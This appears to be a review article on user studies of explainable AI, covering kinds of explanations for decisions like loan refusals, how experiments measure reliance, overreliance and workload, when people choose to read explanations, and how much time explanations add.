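# User studies of explanations from AI systems: why end users find explanations hard to use, distracting or slow

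## What AI explanations are and how user studies test them

An AI explanation is information shown with an AI system's output to tell the user why the system produced that output. It may be a chart of influential factors, a few similar past cases, a rule or a short written reason. The field that develops these explanations is called explainable AI. Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, trace its first work to a program that helped doctors make diagnoses, and find only scattered papers from the 1970s and 1980s. The field grew after 2010 with the spread of machine learning, whose models are often accurate but too complex for anyone to read. Law has also increased the demand for explanations. Binns and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, note that European law gives people limited rights to information about the logic behind automated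 decisions such as loan approvals.

Most work in the field is on methods for producing explanations. Researchers who run user studies examine whether people read the explanations, how long that takes, what they make of them and whether they make better decisions.

### One loan, five explanations

Suppose a bank's model recommends refusing a loan of 12,000 to an applicant who earns 30,000 a year, missed a payment last year and has held the same job for eight years. A loan officer might see any of the following explanations next to the word "refuse" (the figures are invented).

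| Kind of explanation | What appears on the screen |
|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Towards refusal: income 0.21, missed payment 0.14, loan amount 0.06. Towards approval: years in the same job 0.09. |
| Example-based | The three most similar past applications, with the model's output for each: refuse, refuse, approve. |
| Rule | If income is under 32,000 and there is a missed payment in the last year, refuse. Precision 96%, coverage 7%. |
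| Counterfactual | With 2,000 more income, yes. |
| Written rationale | The income is low for a loan of this size, and the missed payment points to a risk of late repayment. |

A feature attribution scores how much each input contributed to the output. Cau and Spano (2025) used a common attribution method called SHAP in their study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*. In principle, SHAP adds the applicant's details one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how far each detail moves the model's output. The result ranks the details and gives the size of each one's effect. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) uses its own loan example to point out that this result doesn't include what the applicant should change. For images, a saliency map shows the same kind of score by highlighting the pixels that mattered most,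 for example with a coloured patch over part of a lung on an X-ray.

Example-based explanations show similar or influential past cases. Cau and Spano showed participants the three loan applications in the training data closest to the current one and highlighted the values that differed. Participants saw the model's prediction for each example but not whether the borrower had turned out to be a good risk, so agreement among the three predictions is weak evidence that the model is right.

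A rule states conditions under which the model nearly always gives the same output. Its precision is the share of cases meeting those conditions that get that output, and its coverage is the share of all cases that meet the conditions. Cau and Spano required a precision of 95%.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would flip the output, usually the smallest such change. For a refused loan, it is formally the closest application to the real one that the model would approve. *Interpretable Credit Application Predictions With Counterfactual Explanations* (2018) describes an applicant with an income of $30,000 and a balance of $200, who would have got the loan with $35,000 and $400 "and all other values remained constant". But other values can change. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes an applicant who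 follows such advice and assumes that it will still hold when she is two years older, which the model does not guarantee. One decision may also have several counterfactuals. *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) lists a number of them for a refused loan from the lending platform Lending Club, including that the sum was too large, at $16,122 above the average.

Different kinds of explanation are poor substitutes for one another. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) gives the example of Bob, whose application for life insurance was rejected. The counterfactual explanation "stop smoking" gives him something to do, but he will feel cheated if a friend who smokes got a policy. A rule-based explanation, that every smoker with high blood pressure is rejected, reassures him that he was treated consistently but gives him no advice.

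A written rationale explains an AI system's output in sentences. It can come from a template, a person or a language model. Readers can't tell from fluent wording how closely the rationale matches the system's computation. Written rationales include reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that a language model produces before or alongside its answer.

### Whom the explanation is for

An end user is a person who uses an AI system's output for a task and did not build the system. Both the loan officer and the applicant who wants to know what to do next are end users. Much of the writing on counterfactuals focuses on the applicant, whereas the experiments mostly give participants the officer's role. The counterfactual "With 2,000 more income, yes" is useful to the applicant, but it is less clear how it helps an officer judge whether the refusal is sound.

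End users may be laypeople or experts in the task, but even task experts differ from developers. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) separates domain experts and decision-makers, who rely on a system's outputs, from the data analysts and data scientists who work with its internals. An engineer can easily read a chart of feature scores but may not know what a clinician or a road-safety manager could do about it, while the clinician may know what could be done but have trouble reading the chart.

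Who takes part in a study affects how widely its results apply. Cau and Spano recruited members of the public online, who rated their experience of loan approval at 1.83 on a scale from 1 to 5. Their results may not hold for loan officers. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022), a survey of 97 papers with user studies, describes one experiment in which explanations improved the performance of novices but worsened the performance of experts.

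### The standard experiment

Studies usually give people a series of cases whose true answers the researchers know, and vary what they see on the screen. Some participants decide alone, some see only the AI's answer (the prediction-only condition), and others see the answer with an explanation. Cau and Spano tested all three conditions with 288 participants in six groups: one without AI, one with the AI's prediction, confidence and stated accuracy, and four with all of this plus one kind of explanation. Everyone first practised on eight loan requests with feedback, then decided eight more without feedback, for a bonus of £0.12 per correct decision.

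Only the last two conditions isolate what the explanation does. Write A₀ for people's accuracy alone, A₁ for their accuracy with the prediction only and A₂ for their accuracy with prediction and explanation. Then

A₂ − A₀ = (A₁ − A₀) + (A₂ − A₁).

An explanation's effect is the difference in performance between people who see the AI's answer with an explanation and people who see only the answer. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports studies on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. Working with the AI made people more accurate, but adding explanations did not increase the gain. Comparing only people working alone with people given explained answers would have made the explanations seem helpful, because that difference includes the benefit of the AI's answer.

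Many papers compare one kind of explanation with another and have no control condition without explanations. Rong and colleagues object that one kind will always do best in such a comparison, but its benefit over no explanation remains unknown. A few studies add a placebo group that sees random explanations, which helps to separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of simply being shown one.

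The two conditions also have to match in every other respect. High AI confidence more than tripled the odds that Cau and Spano's participants would agree with the AI (a log-odds of 1.22). If a study showed confidence only alongside explanations, the effect of confidence would look like an effect of the explanations. Results can also depend on how many conditions each participant sees. Slightly over half of the studies that Rong and colleagues surveyed show each participant a single condition, and about 30% take each participant through all of them. Binns and colleagues asked laypeople how just they found automated decisions, and the style of explanation made a difference mainly when the same person saw several styles, though a user of a real system usually sees only one.

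### What the measures can show

Decision accuracy, the share of cases that a person gets right, is the measure closest to what a bank or a patient cares about. It depends heavily on how often the AI is right in the test, which is easy to overlook. In a yes/no task, let p be the share of cases on which the AI is right, a the rate at which people agree with it on those cases, and b the rate at which they agree when it is wrong. Then

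accuracy = p·a + (1 − p)·(1 − b).

If an explanation makes people follow the AI's advice more often without helping them tell good advice from bad, and a and b both rise by 10 percentage points, accuracy changes by 10 × (2p − 1) points. In Cau and Spano's main session, where the AI was right on five cases out of eight, the gain would be 2.5 points. With an AI that was right 83% of the time, it would be 6.6 points.

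It therefore helps to look at a and b directly. Reliance is how often people follow the AI's answer, and overreliance (b) is how often they follow it when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct, which accuracy alone would not have shown. Measuring overreliance requires cases where the AI is wrong, and Cau and Spano deliberately included more of these than a real user would meet. The screen gave the AI's accuracy as about 83%, but its accuracy on the eight cases was 62.5%. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of reliance because a person who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer unaided. Some researchers collect a first answer before showing the AI's and count how many people switch, although this changes the task.

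Time per case is measured from when the case appears to when the person decides. It shows directly how much an explanation slows people down, but not whether they were thinking carefully or confused. Eye tracking adds some of the missing detail. A camera records where people look and for how long, so researchers can see whether they looked at the explanation at all and what they looked at less as a result. A long look can still mean either interest or difficulty.

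Workload is the mental effort that a task demands. The standard questionnaire for measuring it is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they did. People usually fill it in after a block of cases, which makes it hard to trace the effort to one element of the screen. Cau and Spano instead asked one question after every loan, with answers ranging from "very easy" to "very difficult". This measures effort for each case but covers fewer aspects of workload.

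In tests of understanding, people use what they have learned about the model. The most common test is forward simulation, in which they see a new case and predict the model's output. In other tests, they change the inputs to get a given output, identify the features the model uses, or predict when it will be wrong. These tests can identify people who wrongly believe they understand the model; Rong and colleagues note that self-rated understanding often differs from tested understanding. But the tests do not show that anyone would make better loan decisions, and results from such proxy tasks can be misleading.

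User studies measure trust and satisfaction by asking people to rate anything from a single statement ("I trust the system's recommendation") to an established questionnaire's full set of items. These ratings record how people feel about a system, which has some bearing on whether they will keep using it, but they are poor evidence of behaviour. Rong and colleagues report that ratings and observed behaviour often correlate only weakly, and advise researchers to collect both.

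### How often researchers test with people, and what they measure

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Of these, 253 had words in the title or abstract that suggested an evaluation with people. The researchers read those papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had run one. This share is a minimum, because the search missed papers that tested their methods with users but didn't use the right words in the title or abstract. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7%. However, they also cite an earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which found that one in five had evaluated with users. The samples differ, but the size of the gap suggests that the keyword search missed many studies.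 By either estimate, a large majority of papers include no evaluation with users.

The existing tests vary in quality. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part. Many tested students even though the intended users were pilots or doctors, and many asked participants little more than a yes-or-no question about whether the explanation was explainable.

Two reviews make it possible to count what researchers measure. The survey by Rong and colleagues covers all fields, and *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies with working AI models. A study can appear in several rows.

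| Measure | 97 papers, all fields | 82 healthcare studies |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 31 | 30 |
| Understanding | 25 by test, 22 by self-rating | 33, of which 17 by self-rating only |
| Decision performance | 20 | 23 |
| Satisfaction | 10 | 11 |
| Workload | 5 | 20 |
| Speed | no separate count | 12, of which 8 timed people |
| Agreement with the AI, or decisions changed | counted under trust | about 10 |

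Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues' own figure for "reliance" is 2, but they use the word to mean a willingness to hand control to the machine. The last row is closer to the meaning used here. Neither review has a category for eye movements.

The effort and time that explanations take are among the things researchers measure least. Five studies in each review used NASA-TLX, a workload questionnaire, and eight of the 82 healthcare studies recorded times. Most of the healthcare studies (58) showed feature attributions, while 14 showed examples, 10 showed rules and 8 showed counterfactuals. About half of the purely quantitative healthcare studies (21 of 41) had 16 participants or fewer, so a finding of "no difference" in those studies is weak evidence that there is none.

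In most of these studies, participants received a fixed explanation. In a human-in-the-loop design, people's actions determine what explanation they get, or change the model itself. For example, the loan officer might ask what the output would be at an income of 32,000, open further detail only when a case looks odd, or correct the model's use of a missed payment that was the bank's own error. Rong and colleagues conclude from their survey that interactivity has positive effects on trust, understanding and usability. There is little evidence on this in healthcare, where only 18 of the 82 systems had any interactive element, and only two of those 18 studies examined whether users felt in control.

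## When people choose to read an explanation

Experiments usually put the explanation on the screen whether or not anyone asks for it. Outside the laboratory, people can ignore it, and they often have to click to see it. Bunt, Lount and Lauzon (2012), in *Are Explanations Always Important?*, studied "low-cost" systems already in everyday use, which tailor their behaviour to the user. The 21 people interviewed tended to think that viewing an explanation would take more effort than it was worth, and they did not always need one to make sense of a system. Fourteen people then kept a diary for two weeks, and wanted an explanation in 7% of their entries. That is a rough figure from a small group, and a loan officer might well want explanations more often than someone using a system whose mistakes matter little.

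*Explanations from intelligent systems* (Gregor and Benbasat, 1999) reviewed studies that mostly tested knowledge-based systems, programs that reason from stored expert knowledge. Gregor and Benbasat concluded that people will not use explanations if getting them takes too much effort. They advised designers to show explanations automatically where this is unobtrusive, and otherwise to put them behind a link. According to the review, explanations matter to people when something looks wrong, when they want to learn, or when they lack specific knowledge that the problem requires.

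Users may not read an explanation even when it is one click away. *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), a case study of how users differ, describes a tutoring system that gave hints with optional explanations. Six users never opened an explanation. Some said the hint was already clear enough, and others had not wanted an explanation.

People do open supporting material when it is easy to reach and helps with the task. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 online participants to judge an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Participants could open each of the two documents the AI had used as evidence with one click, in the same window. Most participants (64%) opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. In earlier studies where the evidence was behind links to outside websites, people clicked between 10% and 28% of the time.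 Easier access probably does not explain the whole difference. Participants had to choose between using the AI's prediction and doing more research, which encourages checking, and they had up to five minutes per claim.

Warren and colleagues also varied the explanation next to the verdict. Participants who saw only the verdict and a certainty score were the most likely to open all the evidence (83%). The figure was 57% with a written explanation of the verdict and 55% with a written explanation of the AI's uncertainty. The written explanations seem to have replaced some of people's reading of the evidence.

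Some people will ask for explanations even when they are penalized for it. *Can You Explain That?* (2019) describes a competition in which about 60 people in six teams worked with an AI to identify a secret image. Teams lost two points and some time when they asked for explanations, yet they used them in 61.2% of the first 103 games and 91.3% of the next 103. They won 47% of the games in which they used explanations and 28% of the others, but the explanations may not have caused this difference, because the teams chose when to ask. Still, the players evidently came to think the explanations were worth the penalty.

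### Reading as a choice between costs and benefits

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, developed the idea that explanations take effort to use into a general account of when people engage with them. A person who sees an AI's answer can rely on it, which takes almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the answer, using an explanation if there is one. People weigh what each strategy demands, mainly time and mental effort, against its benefits, such as pay or professional pride. They then choose the one that seems more worthwhile, though not necessarily consciously. Those who rely on the AI accept its wrong answers along with its right ones, and accepting the wrong ones is called overreliance.

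On this account, an explanation reduces overreliance only if it makes checking the AI's answer easy enough that people do it instead of simply accepting the answer. That is unlikely when the task is easy, because people can check the answer unaided, or when the explanation takes as much work to follow as the task itself. For example, a written argument about a passage may be at least as long as the passage. Explanations should make the most difference when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to follow.

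The following example uses invented figures. A correct answer pays 10 cents, a second of effort costs the person the equivalent of 0.2 cents, and the AI is right 80% of the time. Accepting the AI's answer takes 2 seconds, so it is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2 = 7.6 cents.

Checking until certain takes t seconds and is worth 10 − 0.2t cents. This is more than the 7.6 cents from accepting the answer unchecked only if checking takes less than 12 seconds. Suppose an explanation cuts the checking time by a quarter, from 40 seconds to 30. The value of checking rises from 2 cents to 4, still well below 7.6, so a person who weighs costs and benefits will continue to accept the answer unchecked. An explanation that cut the time to 8 seconds would lead them to check.

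More generally, let R be the payment for a correct answer, c the cost of a second's effort, p the chance that the AI is right and s the time it takes to accept. Checking to certainty pays when

t < s + (1 − p)R/c.

If the payment rises to 50 cents, the limit increases from 12 seconds to 52, and checking is worthwhile even without an explanation. With the original payment and an AI that is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to 4.5 seconds. A more accurate AI gives people less reason to read its explanations, although its remaining errors may be just as serious.

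It is generous to assume that an explanation makes the person certain of the right answer, because a chart of influential factors does not prove that a loan decision is right. If reading the chart raised the person's chance of a correct answer only from 80% to 85%, it would be worth 8.5 − 0.2t cents, and would pay only if it took less than 4.5 seconds.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derive a similar condition for a person who can either accept the AI's answer or solve the problem alone. With a reward γ for a correct answer, a penalty β for a wrong one and an effort cost λ for solving, the person does best to accept whenever

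P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − λ/(γ + β).

The last term, the allowance for effort, is 0.2 if the reward is 10 cents, there is no penalty and the effort is valued at 2 cents. A person who would be right 95% of the time then still does better to accept an AI that is right 80% of the time. A person can therefore over-rely on an AI even if they know exactly how accurate it is and reason correctly.

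### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account by asking people which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies. It explained each suggestion by highlighting its path on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could see the mistake. Participants practised with feedback and then worked without it.

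The studies varied the size of the maze, the form of the explanation and the payment. The figures in brackets below are the statistical model's estimates of each reduction in overreliance, with 95% intervals. They are not percentage points, and an interval that includes zero is consistent with no effect.

| Study | Participants | What varied | What happened to overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 | Maze size; prediction only or highlighted path | Easy maze: no difference (0.16; −1.68 to 2.17). Medium: no clear difference (0.92; −0.31 to 2.08). Hard: lower with the path (1.74; 0.89 to 2.76). |
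| 2 | 340, of whom 170 were new | Path highlighted, or written out as "left, up, right" | Lower with the highlighted path, on medium mazes (1.63; 0.56 to 2.78) and hard ones (1.63; 0.69 to 2.57). |
| 3 | 286, of whom 31 were new | How obvious the explanation made the AI's mistake | Zero when the path turned blue after crossing a wall. |
| 4 | 114 | 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | Lower at 50 cents (0.93; 0.41 to 1.46). |
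| 5 | 76 | Maze size and form of explanation | Not the outcome; the study priced the explanations. |

Overreliance fell on hard mazes when the explanation was a highlighted path that people could check at a glance, which is where the account most clearly predicts a drop. The highlighted path also raised accuracy on those mazes, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. Written directions, which readers had to trace through the maze step by step, did no better than the prediction alone. The fourth study, with new participants, also found that the highlighted path reduced overreliance on hard mazes.

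The fifth study measured how much people valued an explanation. Participants repeatedly chose between solving a maze with only the prediction, for 100 credits, and solving one with an explanation as well, for fewer credits. The lower payment moved up or down after each choice until participants found the two options roughly equal. People would give up about 17 credits more for an explanation on medium mazes than on easy ones, and about 19 more for an explanation that highlighted the path than for a written one.

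The support is less complete than the total of 731 participants suggests. Studies 2 and 3 reused most of their data from earlier groups, and only 15 people saw the path that turned blue. Vasconcelos and colleagues had also predicted a reduction on medium mazes and did not find one. (A figure caption in the workshop version, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *When Do XAI Methods Work?*, reports a reduction there, but the model in the same paper does not support it.)

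Before the maze studies, the team had registered two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text, with the relevant words highlighted as the explanation. The effects did not look large, and the team stopped both studies early. They thought, plausibly, that the hard version, which used five paragraphs instead of one, was not really hard, since many participants wrote that they had skimmed or searched the text. They similarly suggest that Bansal and colleagues found no reduction in overreliance because one of their tasks was too easy and the explanations in another were too complicated. But unless someone measures beforehand how much effort the task and the explanation require, researchers can reconcile almost any null result with their account by saying that the task was too easy or the explanation too complicated.

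Mazes also favour explanations, because a complete path shows whether the answer is right. A feature attribution for a loan cannot do this, a difference that Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) accepts that the account can explain why explanations do not always help, but argues that limitations prevent it from being extended to human-AI collaboration in general.

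### Who reads closely, and when

The maze studies measured engagement with explanations indirectly, by whether people accepted wrong answers. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) measured it more directly, by timing people's decisions. Participants predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out, first from a table of data and then again after seeing the AI's suggestion, and both steps were timed. The analysis covers 283 people with 15 cases each. Of these people, 72 saw no explanation, 74 saw highlighting in the data table, 74 saw a written explanation and 63 saw a bar chart. All three types of explanation showed the importance of each item of data.

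The team wanted to compare how these formats affected trust and assumed that everyone would read the explanations. But in 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than 5 seconds on the final choice. The median time was 5.9 seconds, and the mean was 13.2 seconds because a few people took minutes. These averages include the group that had no explanation to read.

In the second round of data collection, the researchers hid an instruction to choose the wrong option inside one explanation. Among people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87% did not follow it. This was a harsh test of whether people read the explanation, because it came with the easiest case, the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, and anyone who read the instruction but was unwilling to give a wrong answer would also have failed.

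Quick choices were no less accurate than slower ones, which counts against Spillner and colleagues' initial suspicion that the quick participants were not trying.

| Time taken for the choice | First choice correct | Final choice correct |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 65.4% | 75.1% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 66.8% | 73.3% |
| 5 to 20 seconds | 63.4% | 72.7% |
| Over 20 seconds | 64.6% | 66.8% |

First choices were about equally accurate however long they took, but final choices were least accurate when people took longest, perhaps because they spent more time on cases they found difficult. Overall accuracy rose from 65.5% before the AI's suggestion to 72.3% after it, so the second screen helped participants, even at a glance. Much of this gain could have come from the suggestion alone, since the AI was right on 73% of cases.

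When the AI agreed with participants, they spent 54% as long on the final choice as when it did not. Spillner and colleagues found that each doubling of the time spent on the first choice went with 26% more time on the final one, and suggest that unsure participants gave the AI's reasons more attention. Compared with no explanation, participants took 1.9 times as long with highlighting, 3.2 times as long with the bar chart and 4.0 times as long with the text, though a paragraph takes longer to read than a coloured table however interested the reader is. Experience with AI and self-rated knowledge of the subject did not predict how long participants took.

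One would expect this effect of disagreement from Gregor and Benbasat's review, since disagreement is a sign that something may be wrong. The effect also makes sense when the benefit of checking is weighed against the time it takes. If a participant is right 65.5% of the time, the AI is right 73% of the time, and their errors are independent, then the AI is right about 84% of the time when they agree and only about 59% when they disagree. At the invented prices used earlier, disagreement raises the longest check worth making from about 10 seconds to about 23. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because some cases are hard for everyone, but a check should still be worth more after a disagreement.

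Reading for longer did not make people much better at judging the AI's advice. When the AI disagreed with them, participants switched to its answer 48% of the time if it was right and 34% if it was wrong. Written explanations multiplied the odds of switching by 6.5 and bar charts by 4.9, while highlighting had no clear effect. People without AI experience who had written explanations spent more time and became easier to persuade, but hardly got better at telling good advice from bad. They switched in 76.7% of the cases where the AI was right and 73.3% of those where it was wrong.

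### Strategy, habit or bias

The main alternative to the strategic account is that people skip or misuse explanations because of how they think by default, without considering whether the explanation is worth reading. Psychologists often distinguish fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. On this view, the AI's answer anchors a person's judgement before they start to think deliberately, and the mere presence of an explanation makes the answer look trustworthy.

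Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an experiment in which explanations containing no information raised trust in a recommender system nearly as much as real ones. Warren and colleagues describe another in which people overrelied less on a language model when its answers listed sources, although they clicked on a source only 22–28% of the time. The sources had some effect on people who never opened them. Spillner and colleagues suspect that explanations have a similar effect, and say they often notice that a chatbot has given a source without looking at its contents.

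Varying payment can help distinguish the two views, because a fixed bias should not change with the amount at stake. In the fourth maze study, the same people overrelied less when a correct answer paid 50 cents than when it paid 1 cent. Holstein and colleagues report a much larger effect. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify distorted photographs. The screen showed the AI's answer and confidence but no explanation. With ordinary payment, participants accepted the AI's answer without trying the problem 50.5% of the time. A bonus for every correct answer they worked out themselves cut this to 13.0%, and a bonus only where the AI's confidence was low cut it to 19.9%.

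Those figures overstate how much more people thought. The bonus went to anyone who chose to solve the problem and got it right, even if their answer matched the AI's. With the general bonus, which applied to every photograph, the rate at which people chose to solve the problem and then entered the AI's answer rose from 17.3% to 45.4%, and some wrote that they did so for the money. Accuracy barely changed, from 64.3% with ordinary payment to 63.2% with the general bonus and 65.3% with the selective one. On photographs where the AI did better than people, acceptance of its advice fell from 73.4% to 29.7% with the general bonus. The experiment shows that people respond to payment, but the bonus rewarded working alone rather than checking the AI.

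The group with ordinary payment is more informative about everyday behaviour. These participants accepted the AI's answer for 73.4% of the photographs where the AI did better than people, and for 22.1% of those where people did better. Guided by the AI's confidence, they put their effort roughly where it was useful. In the fact-checking study by Warren and colleagues, people who trusted the AI less reported using the evidence more, although the correlation was modest (r = −0.29). If people always accepted whatever the AI suggested, neither result would occur.

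Personal habit can also explain only a limited part of the variation in the timings that Spillner and colleagues recorded. After their model accounted for the format, the AI's agreement and the time of the first choice, stable differences between participants made up about a quarter of the remaining variation. Most of the rest was variation between cases for the same person. This does not rule out a habit that everyone shares, such as glancing at the explanation and stopping if nothing looks odd.

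Such a habit may be hard to tell apart from a strategy. Vasconcelos and colleagues say people weigh effort against benefit subconsciously, and claim only that overreliance is "at least, in part, a strategic choice". Some of their results fit either account. A path that turns blue at a wall makes checking easier, but it may also draw the attention of someone who did not intend to check. Cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes people think before they accept an answer, could work by interrupting a habit or by making acceptance take more effort.

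People can't know exactly how useful an explanation will be before they read it. They have to judge by how useful earlier explanations were and by cues such as disagreement or low confidence, as the players of the image game seem to have done when they asked for more and more explanations. The evidence fits this kind of rough, learned estimate better than it fits careful calculation or a fixed bias. It also suggests that making a mistake obvious at a glance could have a much larger effect than slightly shortening an explanation, which will often have none.

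People who look closely only when something seems wrong will miss mistakes that they and the AI both make. Given the accuracies in the drop-out study, about 16% of the answers on which the person and the AI agreed would be wrong if their errors were independent. When the AI confirmed a participant's answer, the participant then reversed it in 0.68% of cases.

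## How much time explanations take

Some researchers give everyone an explanation and time how long people take as its length or wording varies, which shows what makes an explanation slow to use. Others also time people when they see only the AI's prediction, which shows how much time the explanation adds.

### What makes a rule slow to use

The most detailed measurements of wording and length come from two sets of experiments by overlapping teams, reported in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) and *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019). Both used "if … then" rules about aliens, so that nobody could answer from prior knowledge. The rules linked an alien's circumstances to the foods it likes in one version, and symptoms to medicines in the other. Participants in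 the 2018 experiments saw a recommendation and checked whether it followed from the rules. Those in the 2019 experiments also had to work out a recommendation themselves, and say whether changing one circumstance would make a recommendation right or wrong.

The teams varied the number of lines (from 2 to 10), the number of items that each line recommended, and how often the same condition came up. They also varied the number of newly defined concepts. For example, one line might define "windy" as "checking the news or coughing", and a later line would use "windy". In half of these questions, the rules instead spelled out the full condition wherever it was needed.

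The table gives the estimated seconds that each change added, for the food version and then the medicine version.

| Change to the rules | Narayanan and colleagues | Lage and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 3.8; 3.3 | 1.0; 1.2 |
| One more item recommended per line | 1.3; 1.7 | 1.6; 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 8.4; 4.6 | 5.9; 6.0 |
| Naming the concepts instead of spelling them out | 15.3; 11.8 | 7.9; 13.0 |
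| One more repetition of a condition | 2.4; 2.1 | 0.9; 1.9 |

New concepts slowed people most in the 2019 experiments. Going from one concept to five added more than 20 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added about 10. Repetition had no reliable effect. The effect of length is less certain, because the same eight extra lines added 26 to 30 seconds in 2018. The 2019 paper's results on length are also inconsistent, since the text reports a significant effect only for food but the table shows lower p-values for medicine.

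Named concepts slowed people down, although both teams had expected them to save time. Narayanan and colleagues suggest that people may have been frustrated at having to combine several relevant lines instead of reading one. If the same holds for loans, a rule that refuses applicants with "unstable finances", defined elsewhere as a missed payment or an overdrawn account, would take longer to check than a rule that states those conditions directly.

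The task affected response time about as much as the way the rules were written. Lage and colleagues found that participants took 9 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about a changed circumstance than to work out a recommendation. When the rules were more complex, participants took longer but did not clearly make more mistakes, probably because the instructions told them to put accuracy before speed. The team suggests that developers could use such results to decide which kinds of complexity to limit.

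These times come from people who had to use the explanation because they could not answer without the rules, whereas a loan officer can ignore a rule that takes too long. The analyses cover 452 of the 600 people recruited in 2018 and 367 of the 900 recruited in 2019. Most of the others were excluded for failing practice questions, so the remaining participants were fairly capable. The analyses also count only the times for correct answers.

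### Comparisons with no explanation

When people are free to ignore the explanation, the delay is often small. Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked 1,058 online participants to guess people's ages from photographs. Participants took 5.7 seconds per image alone, 5.2 seconds with the model's prediction, and 5.9 seconds with the prediction and a saliency map. The map added 0.7 seconds, slightly more than the prediction had saved. Another group took 6.4 seconds with no map, but with the AI introduced as a teammate called Pat and its picture shown beside each prediction. Chu and colleagues give no ranges or significance tests for these times, so the order of the conditions could be due to chance.

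The extra 0.7 seconds did little to improve accuracy. The average error fell from 10.0 years to 8.4 with the prediction, and the further fall to 8.0 with the map was not statistically significant. With random maps unrelated to the photograph, the error was 8.7 years, which was not significantly different either.

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) found similar results with a slower task. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, 34 people with programming experience each decided whether to accept nine proposed code changes, three in each of three conditions.

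| What participants saw | Mean time | Median time | Longest time | Agreed with the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation to accept or reject | 164 s | 132 s | 1,143 s | 67% |
| Recommendation and review comments | 148 s | 124 s | 419 s | 89% |
| Recommendation, comments and detailed explanations linked to highlighted code | 166 s | 130 s | 1,157 s | 77% |

The differences in time were not statistically significant (p = 0.57), but review comments raised agreement with the AI. They also made participants more accurate, judged against the real project's decisions, because the AI's recommendations always matched those decisions. The study therefore doesn't show what effect the comments would have had if a recommendation had been wrong.

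Participants probably did not read everything. The comments averaged 320 words and the detailed explanations another 473, which together take over three minutes to read at an ordinary speed of 240 words a minute. But half the reviews in that condition took 130 seconds or less, including the time to look at the code and type a reason for the decision. The detailed explanations appeared only when participants moved the cursor over a highlighted fragment, so they were easy to skip. The comments may also have saved time by giving participants something to write as their reason.

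### Differences between formats

In the widest comparison of explanation formats, the format had no significant effect on how long participants took or how many questions they got right. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence: Evaluating the Objective and Subjective Impacts of xAI on Human-Agent Interaction*, divided 286 online participants into eight groups. Seven saw an explanation with each of the AI's suggestions, and one saw the suggestions alone. Participants answered 14 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as which season would suit a hiker with allergies. The paper doesn't give times for the separate groups.

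Participants thought some formats explained the AI's suggestions better than others. On a 30-question survey, counterfactuals scored highest (177), followed by similar past cases (172), a sentence naming the most relevant feature (170), feature scores (167) and decision trees (164). A table of probabilities scored 145, significantly lower than any other format. Counterfactuals were the only format that scored significantly higher than no explanation (158). So people can find one explanation clearer than another without working noticeably faster with it.

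This seems to conflict with the study of student drop-out by Spillner and colleagues, in which participants took longer to make their final choice with all three explanation formats than with the prediction alone, and longest with text. There was clearly a delay, but its size is uncertain. For text, the 95% interval runs from 2.7 to 5.9 times as long.

The studies timed different things. The delays that Spillner and colleagues found are only for the final choice, which people made after studying the case. Silva and colleagues timed the whole main task, in which people also read each scenario, rated two statements and saw the correct answer. If an explanation makes a 3-second step take four times as long, it adds 9 seconds. Adding 9 seconds to a three-minute task lengthens it by 5%, which a study could easily miss.

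Measured response times can also exclude some of the reading time. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found slower responses to extremely persuasive explanations, but it displayed explanations word by word and started timing only after the last word appeared.

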